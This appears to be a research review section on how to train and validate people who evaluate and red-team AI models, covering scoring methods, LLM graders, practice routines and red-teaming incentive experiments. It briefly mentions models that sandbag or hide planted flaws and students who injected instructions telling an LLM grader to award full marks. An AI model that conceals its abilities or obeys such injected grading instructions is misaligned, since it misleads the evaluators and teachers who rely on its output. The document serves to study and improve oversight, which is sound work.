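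Hundl and colleagues report that all 901 cases were satisfactory, so the true failure rate is probably below about 0.4 per cent. However, the standard was sometimes lenient. An analyst who found no fingerprints on an object passed if they had used the right procedure. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box and skipped the fingerprint work the officer had asked for.

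Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, found that firearms examiners made no false matches or false exclusions in 51 mock cases. But the examiners answered "inconclusive" for 31 per cent of the pairs from the same gun and 74 per cent of the pairs from different guns. The laboratory had made some items difficult on purpose, and it accepts an inconclusive answer if the marks are poor. Even so, the examiners avoided errors partly by not saying whether pairs matched. Two examiners had to agree on every conclusion, so the results measure the laboratory's procedure better than they measure any one examiner's skill. The quality division also lost the correct answers for 12 comparisons, in some cases because the invisible ink that identified the bullets had rubbed off.

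Few studies compare open and blind tests, and those that do are old. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples disguised as routine work than on samples they knew were tests. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988), fifty laboratories received samples both ways and appeared to miss more drugs in the blind ones, although the researchers had considerable trouble running the blind part. Both results support the suspicion that people work more carefully when they know they are being tested, and so favour the proposal to hide some test cases in AI evaluators' routine work.

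### Forecasts that come true or don't

Forecasts can be checked against what happened, though only after a wait. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Some researchers use the original definition, which adds the squared difference for the event happening to the one for it not happening. This doubles the scores to 0.08 and 1.28, so readers have to know which definition a study used.

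A little algebra shows why the score rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and it is zero when p equals q.

Between 2011 and 2015 the American intelligence services' research agency ran a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to receive less than an hour of training. The training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened, to update their forecasts when news arrived, and to review their mistakes. In 2016 Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock reported that the trained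 volunteers' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than the untrained volunteers' in each of the four years. Lower Brier scores are better, so a 10 per cent improvement would take a score from 0.20 to 0.18.

This is the strongest evidence in this section that training improves judgement where feedback is slow. The assignment was random, the questions were real, and the result held four times. However, the questions all had clear answers that became known within a limited time, unlike many questions about an AI model's safety. The untrained group took no alternative course, so some of the benefit may have come from taking any course at all.

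Forecasting skill also lasts. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between individuals' results in one year and the next.

The luck term makes progress hard to see in one person. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 0.8 for events that happen 80 per cent of the time, and another says 0.7. Their expected scores are 0.16 and 0.17. Both would need to answer about 500 such questions for a researcher to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. The training trials could detect small gains because they had large groups, but a single trainee could not rely on the Brier score to show whether last month's practice had helped.

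### Consistency as a substitute for an answer key

Some questions never get an answer. For these, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that needs only the judge's own ratings. Experts, they reasoned, should give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to the same case when they meet it again:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between the average ratings of different cases, multiplied by the number of times the judge rates each case. Inconsistency is the variance among repeated ratings of the same case, averaged across cases. A high index means that the judge separates the cases clearly and consistently.

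Suppose three auditors rate four models from 0 to 10 for signs of a hidden flaw, and later rate disguised copies of the same models. Models A and B are flawed, and C and D are clean.

| Auditor | A | B | C | D | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, 9 | 7, 8 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 24.7 | 0.5 | 49 |
| Ben | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 8, 7 | 9, 8 | 24.7 | 0.5 | 49 |
| Chloe | 9, 5 | 8, 6 | 4, 2 | 5, 1 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 2 |

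Ana's average ratings are 8.5, 7.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Their variance is 12.3. She rated each model twice, so this is doubled to 24.7. Her two ratings of each model differ by one point, which gives a variance of 0.5, and 24.7 divided by 0.5 is about 49.

Ben suspects the clean models and trusts the flawed ones, but he does so consistently, so he gets the same index as Ana. Chloe correctly rates both flawed models above both clean ones on average, but she scores only 2 because her ratings are inconsistent. An employer who hired by the index would therefore choose Ben over Chloe.

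Ben's mistake is realistic. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, an auditor who always treated double negatives as a warning sign would have been perfectly consistent and still flagged a clean model. A high score on the index therefore shows only that a person is following some rule, even if the rule is wrong. A low score does indicate poor judgement, because nobody can be accurate while contradicting themselves.

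Some evidence suggests that the index tracks expertise. In 2002 Shanteau, Weiss and two colleagues applied it to data from earlier studies and found that it correctly distinguished groups of auditors with different levels of expertise. But they defined expertise by training and experience, not measured accuracy. The index also requires judges to assess the same cases again without recognising them, and an evaluator who has spent a week on a model will probably remember it.

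### Agreement with skilled peers

Another approach is to score people by how close they come to a group of good judges. If c is the median estimate of skilled peers, a forecaster who says p gets

peer score = average of (p − c)²

The organiser can calculate the peer score on the day of the forecast. If the peers are close to the true probability, the peer score also avoids the luck that makes the Brier score noisy. In the example above, with peers at 0.8, the forecaster who says 0.8 scores 0 on every question and the one who says 0.7 scores 0.01, whatever the outcome.

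For yes-or-no judgements the logic is easy to follow. If one person is right with probability a, a peer is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If peers are right 70 per cent of the time, a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with them on 66 per cent of cases, and a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree on 54 per cent. If the peers are right only 40 per cent of the time, the better judge will look worse, because he or she will agree with them on 42 per cent of cases and the weaker judge will agree on 48 per cent.

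Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with data on breast and skin cancer diagnoses, geopolitical forecasts and general knowledge. In each, people whose decisions agreed more with those of others were also more accurate, so agreement helped to identify the best performers without an answer key. The researchers could check this because they knew the correct answers in all these datasets, and they could also see that the average participant did better than chance.

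That may not hold on hard new problems. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' game, agreeing with the blue team would have been a sign of error. AI evaluators with similar backgrounds are also unlikely to make independent errors. Peer scoring will penalise someone who notices what everyone else has missed. If the peers put the chance of a hidden flaw at 0.3 and an auditor correctly says 0.9, the auditor gets a peer score of 0.36, although the Brier score would be an excellent 0.01. A trainer could reduce this risk by choosing only peers who have done well on cases with known answers, and by reading the reasons behind any large disagreement before penalising it.

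People who know they will be scored against their peers may try to guess what those peers will say. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock used this in a method they call reciprocal scoring. It pays forecasters to predict the estimate of another skilled group, on the theory that the best way to do so is to work out the truth. On questions whose outcomes became known, they found these forecasters about as accurate as people paid for matching the outcomes.

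### Checking an automated scorer against people

Having skilled peers grade people's work is expensive, so researchers have begun using language models to grade it against a rubric, a written description of what each grade requires. Two studies from 2026 show how to check the models' grading.

*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model scorer that rates clinicians' conversations with simulated patients on three skills. Recordings of the conversations had already been scored by people who had played the patients and by four others who had watched the videos independently. The researchers gave ten versions of the scorer the transcripts and the same rubric, then chose the version that agreed best with the human raters overall.

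They then compared each rater, human or machine, with the average of the other human raters. The machine's correlation was 0.76, and the human raters' correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.83. This is a better check than a single correlation because it shows how much agreement to expect between competent people. The machine had a slight advantage because its comparison average included one more rater and was therefore less noisy. When the ratings from the people who had played the patients were excluded, the machine's correlation was 0.72.

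The machine's scores matched people's ratings less closely on how explicitly clinicians spoke than they did overall, with a correlation of only 0.43. When 59 new participants each held two conversations, their scores rose significantly on the other two skills but not on this one. The participants may not have improved at it, or the scorer may not have detected the improvement. Participants who had previously taken communication training scored slightly higher than those who hadn't (0.47 against 0.43), but this is modest support for the scorer because the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also chose the scorer using the same ratings that they used to report its accuracy, which tends to make the chosen scorer look better than it is. They recommend testing it on an independent sample.

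For one of the tests in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), experts and a language model both graded 280 school students' work on a creative task. The researchers used 100 submissions to improve the rubric and the model's instructions, and held back the other 180 to check the result. The experts' and the model's total marks correlated at 0.88. Agreement on individual items was lower, with a kappa of 0.66, because errors on single items partly cancel out in a total.

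The same researchers also measured how people handle conflict and manage a project in conversation with AI teammates. Two human experts agreed only moderately even after several rounds of practice, with kappas between 0.45 and 0.64, and the model agreed with them about as well as they did with each other. That makes the model a reasonable replacement for a second expert, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct. A rubric also can't help when a person has no opportunity to show the skill, for example when the teammates never argue. To create that opportunity, the researchers had another language model steer the teammates into conflict, and 85 per cent of those conversations contained enough evidence to score conflict resolution.

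Globerson and colleagues describe evidence from managers or teachers as the most reliable test of criterion validity, but consider it largely impractical. They instead had a language model play participants at specified skill levels and checked whether the scorer recovered those levels. This can expose a scorer that misapplies its rubric, but it can't show that the rubric describes what good colleagues do, because the simulated participants acted out the same rubric.

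### The validation steps these cases share

Together, the studies from these professions suggest a sequence of steps for building a test of evaluators or red-teamers, though none of the professions has carried out every step.

1. Establish the answers independently of the people taking the test, and record them where they can't get lost. If there are no answers, say what replaces them and how it can fail.
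2. Include cases of widely varying difficulty, and try them out first.
3. Write the scoring rule before the test, including what an inconclusive answer is worth and how false alarms count.
4. Give everyone the same material, or versions of proven equal difficulty.
5. Remove clues, such as artefacts in planted cases or the expectation that something must be wrong, and hide some cases in ordinary work.
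6. Measure reliability by repeating disguised cases and retesting people after several months.
7. Check every scorer, human or automated, against several independent raters on work that played no part in developing it, and report each skill separately.
8. Compare scores with later results at work, using an outcome that people can't improve merely by raising more alarms.
9. Replace cases as they leak or go out of date, and then check the new ones.

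Comparing test scores with later work requires the most people. If test scores and real results correlate at about 0.2, as the English mammography figures suggest, researchers need roughly 190 testers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the relationship. English breast screening had 447 readers who did the same job and had three years of comparable records. AI companies and evaluation organisations would probably have to pool their records to come close to that number.

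## Practice routines proposed for evaluators and red-teamers

A validated test for evaluators may take years to build, and people who test AI systems need to improve in the meantime. Several writers, most of them in related fields, have proposed ways to practise without an agreed measure, but hardly anyone has tried these proposals on more than a few people.

### Practising one part of the job

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have the same problem as evaluators, but worse. A project can last for years, and researchers rarely know which next step is correct, even after taking one. They can't rehearse whole projects, but they can practise component skills on tasks that give quick feedback, such as solving physics problems with known answers, or publishing something short every week to see whether readers understand it.

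The components of a skill with the best feedback may not be the ones that matter most. Solving textbook problems probably makes someone a better researcher, but the same hours might be more useful spent on something else. Evaluators have less of this problem because some quick exercises are very close to their actual work. They can predict how a model will respond to a prompt and then run the prompt to check, or search a set of transcripts for the one in which the model misbehaved.

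### Building the feedback first

*Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), by a forum software developer who writes as Raemon, goes further. It argues that hard subjects are hard because their feedback is bad, so people should first learn to construct good feedback and then practise with it. Raemon felt only somewhat better at thinking after twelve years of puzzles and a demanding job.

Raemon started with *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little formal physics. The basic exercise was to work on a puzzle until 95 per cent sure of the answer, check it, and then think about how one could have solved it better. Over a longer period, Raemon asked whether the puzzles were getting easier and, over a still longer one, whether Raemon's day job was going better and which other exercises might help with it.

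The 95 per cent target is useful because it exposes overconfidence quickly. Someone who is truly right 95 per cent of the time has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting 16 or fewer puzzles right out of 20, so a score of 16 is a strong sign of overconfidence. The target suits evaluators less well, because the evidence about a model may never justify 95 per cent confidence.

One reader of the post suggested judging feedback by its speed, noise and richness (how much information it contains). An answer key with only the labels "flawed" and "clean" is reliable but gives very little information. To get richer feedback, the reader proposed that forecasters write down their reasoning, so they can use the outcome to correct their whole argument and not just the final number. Doing the same would take an evaluator a few minutes per case.

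Another reader objected that feedback loops work well in engineering, where the goal is known, but badly in the early stages of a science. Charles Darwin set out on his voyage believing that species were fixed, and no exercise with an answer key would have suggested to him that they change. The objection is strong when evaluators are deciding what to look for, since nobody can write an answer key for a danger that nobody has imagined. It is much weaker when they are judging a particular model built for the purpose. Raemon's later series, also called *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, accepts that quick exercises might miss some of what matters, and suggests also predicting the outcomes of one's own plans. An evaluator could do this by writing down, before a week of tests, how likely the tests are to settle the question.

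Raemon had tried the method for only a couple of weeks and thought it too early to say whether it worked. The post sketches a proper test, in which a large group would spend a few months on difficult problems from several very different fields, and researchers would check whether people did better on later problems. The problems would come in random order, so that the later ones were no easier on average than the early ones. A control group would skip the programme. Without such a trial, there is no good reason to think that practising physics puzzles makes anyone better at evaluating AI.

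### What programme evaluators have tried

Programme evaluators judge whether projects such as a school scheme or an aid programme work. Their field is much older than AI evaluation but has a similar gap in its training. In the University of Mississippi's *Practice. Feedback. Repeat* (2025), an evaluator contrasts her 13 years of ballet classes and her swimming drills with her master's course in evaluation, which consisted of lectures, reading and essays. She never carried out an evaluation during the course. She wants trainees to repeat the critical tasks, such as agreeing the scope of an evaluation with a client, designing it and presenting the findings, with feedback from somebody more experienced.

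King and a colleague reviewed four decades of published work on teaching people to become evaluators, and King concludes that relatively little is known about how to do it. AI evaluators may not learn how to do it just because their field has been around longer.

The one promising attempt so far is EvalPractice, an online platform that Mason, who directs the university's evaluation centre, helped to build. It trains people to notice and interpret what is going on around an evaluation, such as a client treating it as a formality. Trainees read many real scenarios, say what they think is happening, and immediately find out how events turned out. In a small six-week trial in 2018, they improved significantly at the basic skills, but the trial left open how to teach the more advanced ones. Mason's summary includes no figure for the gain and no mention of a comparison group, so some of the gain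 may have come from getting used to the exercises.

The most useful idea is to have trainees practise on past model releases. An organiser could give them the evidence available before an old model's release, ask for a verdict, and then reveal the faults found afterwards. The cases would be real, although trainees who remembered the news would have an unfair advantage.

*Scaling Human-Centered AI Red Teaming*, Han and E's statement for a 2026 workshop, proposes making red-teaming itself a form of training. Testers would get feedback, time to reflect and progressively harder work, and would learn to judge how far to trust their own conclusions. The statement presents no data. Even with this training, testers of a live product would not learn what they had missed unless organisers also gave them models with planted faults.

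### The nearest controlled experiments

No controlled study published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have trained people in AI red-teaming or evaluation and then tested them on unseen cases, so there is no effect size to report. Teachers run red-teaming exercises, but the findings they publish can be about the models rather than the students. For example, Tech Policy Press's *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* discusses how safety measures vary between languages.

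The closest evidence comes from an experiment in Walter's doctoral thesis *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), in which 1,565 people estimated the number of dots in images too crowded to count. They had advice from an algorithm that guessed too low under certain conditions. Some people received an explanation of how the algorithm worked, some learned the true number after each round, and others received both or neither. Explanations made people rely on the algorithm less but did not improve their estimates. Learning the true number reduced their reliance too, and it improved their estimates. People given both kinds of help learned to follow the algorithm when it was accurate and to discount it when it wasn't.

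This supports giving trainee evaluators cases with answers instead of more lectures about how models work. But the algorithm's fault was consistent and nobody was trying to hide it, so learning to detect a model that conceals its abilities may be much harder.

Two other experiments in the thesis, run in 2025, involved red-teaming. The 1,075 participants, recruited online, each had three chats in which they tried to make a language model with loose guardrails produce harassing text. A classifier immediately scored every reply from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, the most popular tactics produced average scores between about 0.19 and 0.35, while one less popular tactic scored above 0.5. Walter concludes that red-teamers need explicit training and shouldn't be left to discover good tactics on their own.

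Participants saw their scores at once but still tended to choose weak tactics, so quick feedback alone was evidently not enough in a session that typically lasted about 35 minutes. A teacher might have helped. But participants chose their own tactics, and those who chose the better ones may have been more able to begin with. To find out whether teaching the better tactics works, researchers would have to teach them to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

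Walter also reports that the better half of the participants produced nearly all the valuable results, and recommends putting selection ahead of incentives. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the thesis divides people by their bonuses, which depended on the same scores, so the better half was bound to look better. Correlating people's scores in their first and third chats would better test whether the differences between people were stable.

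### One routine, worked through

The routine below combines several of these ideas. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

Dana is learning to audit models. Today's case is a bank's chatbot from a collection in which about half the models are clean. For each of 20 prompts, she first writes down the probability that the bot will answer in a certain way, such as recommending a particular product. Then she runs the prompts and marks her predictions, which takes a few minutes.

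Next she has two hours to investigate. At the end she writes down a 15 per cent probability that the bot has a planted flaw, her main reason, and what evidence would have changed her mind. Then she opens the answer and learns that the bot recommends the bank's most expensive fund to anyone who mentions being retired. Her Brier score is (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72, much worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50 per cent.

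She can work out what to practise from her records, but not from the score. She held 40 conversations with the bot and never played a retired person, so her weakness in this case was choosing what to test. If a transcript had contained the recommendation and she had overlooked it, she would need practice in reading transcripts. If she had noticed it and still written 15 per cent, she would need practice in weighing evidence.

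She therefore repeats only the part that failed. A colleague gives her short descriptions of ten old cases. For each, she spends ten minutes listing the kinds of users and situations she would try, then checks whether her list includes the one that triggers the flaw. This takes about as long as another full audit but gives her ten attempts at the skill instead of one.

Once a month Dana takes a test of ten short cases that are new to her. She learns only her total score, so that the organiser can reuse the cases with other people. She shouldn't read too much into one month's result. Even if her true accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent over six months, which would be excellent progress, there is about a 31 per cent chance that she will score no higher on the later test than on the earlier one.

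An organiser can learn more by testing a group. If 20 trainees improve by that much, and each gets ten cases per test in random order, as in Raemon's plan, the organiser has roughly a 90 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, assuming the trainees' answers are independent. The organiser would also need a control group that took the tests without the training, since people may improve just by getting used to the format.

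Most of the routine is purposeful practice, since Dana has no teacher. The table shows what is still missing.

| Step | Possible now | Needs an established field or a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's responses | Yes, anyone with access to a model can do it | Figures on how well good evaluators predict |
| Audit a case with a known answer | Yes, using public models or a colleague's | Evidence that the cases represent real work |
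| Compare the verdict with the answer | Yes | A skilled evaluator's notes on the same case |
| Repeat the part that failed | Partly, because Dana has to diagnose herself and invent the drill | A teacher who knows which drill corrects which weakness |
| Take a monthly test | Yes, if somebody else keeps the cases secret | A scale that lets people in different organisations compare results |

The fourth step is the furthest from what Ericsson meant by deliberate practice. Listing possible users for ten minutes may or may not help Dana choose better tests. Finding out would require comparing trainees who do the drill with those who don't.

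### Getting better at the score instead of the work

People who practise for a score may improve at whatever raises it. Suppose a set of models contains 20 planted flaws. In January a red-teamer makes ten successful attacks that expose eight different flaws. In June he makes 40 that expose only five, because he has learned to reword attacks that he already knows will work. His coverage of the flaws has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent. If he has also stopped considering whether a result is serious, his judgement may have declined without affecting his attack count or his coverage.

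People do exploit scoring systems. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (2024) describes a university course with over 1,000 students in which a language model graded assignments. Many students inserted text in their work telling the grader to award full marks. On one assignment, 44 per cent tried this, and only 53 per cent of students said they had never done it. Red-teamers, whose job is to manipulate language models, would presumably be at least as good at it.

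It is less clear that trying to maximise a raw score narrows what people look for. Walter's red-teaming experiments provide some evidence. One group earned bonuses based only on the severity of the harassment, while the other earned them based on severity multiplied by novelty, which measured how far a reply differed in meaning from everything the group had already found. For a reply with a severity of 0.8 and a novelty of 0.37, the first group would earn 80 per cent of the maximum bonus and the second about 30 per cent.

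Lower pay might have discouraged the second group, so the researchers ran another experiment that scored novelty from 1 to 2 when calculating the bonus. The second group could then never earn less than the first for the same severity. The table shows the average for the best reply in each chat, judged by severity times novelty, with novelty on the original scale.

| | Paid for severity | Paid for severity × novelty |
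|---|---|---|
| First experiment: severity | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| First experiment: novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 |
| First experiment: combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| Second experiment: severity | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Second experiment: novelty | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Second experiment: combined score | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The people paid for the combined score did worse on it in both experiments. Their results were significantly less severe and not significantly more novel. They also got lower severity scores when they used the same tactics as the other group, which suggests that pursuing two goals at once distracted them.

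The people paid only for severity found results about as novel as the other group's, so these experiments give little evidence that rewarding a raw score narrows the search, at least within three chats. It could still do so over months of practice, when people have more time to find a trick and rely on it. Nobody seems to have followed red-teamers long enough to see whether their coverage or judgement declines as their attack counts rise, but the danger is plausible enough to guard against.

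### Remedies and the evidence for them

Using several scores is the most obvious remedy. The practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed already value diversity and coverage as well as successful attacks. But Walter's results are a reason not to multiply the scores together and ask people to maximise the product. It may be better to practise one skill at a time and report each score separately in the monthly test. Walter similarly suggests that red-teamers explore broadly first and then concentrate on promising areas, though the experiments did not test this.

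Walter also recommends a minimum severity, below which novelty earns nothing. Among replies with a severity of at least 0.5, those from the group paid for novelty were slightly more novel (0.42 against 0.41 in the first experiment and 0.42 against 0.40 in the second). This may be why Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an earlier draft on the same experiments, say that the incentive raised novelty. But no participant worked under such a minimum. The researchers discarded the less severe replies afterwards, and the people whose replies remained may have differed between the two groups, so the comparison is no longer fully randomized.

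New cases make it harder to succeed from memory. The best evidence for using them comes from the airport studies, in which people who had learned to find certain knives did worse with unfamiliar ones. Those results show that new cases can expose narrow learning, but not that expecting new cases makes people learn more broadly. Ten new cases a month is 120 a year, so an organiser would probably have to generate many of them automatically. The instructions should stay the same when the cases change, because the simulations by Feffer and colleagues suggest that new wording can change the success rate even if the attacker's ability stays constant.

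Blind review would protect against lenient or biased scoring. Researchers at the German economic institute ZEW propose that red-teamers who attack a model should not also validate the results. In training, the reviewer would also not know whose work it was or what score the automated judge had given. The evidence for blinding comes from forensic science, where examiners disagreed with a colleague's conclusion much more often if they hadn't seen it first. There seems to be no comparable study of red-teamers. A blind reviewer can notice that 40 successful attacks are really five, or that a confident verdict rests on weak evidence, but planted cases are still needed to reveal what the trainee missed.
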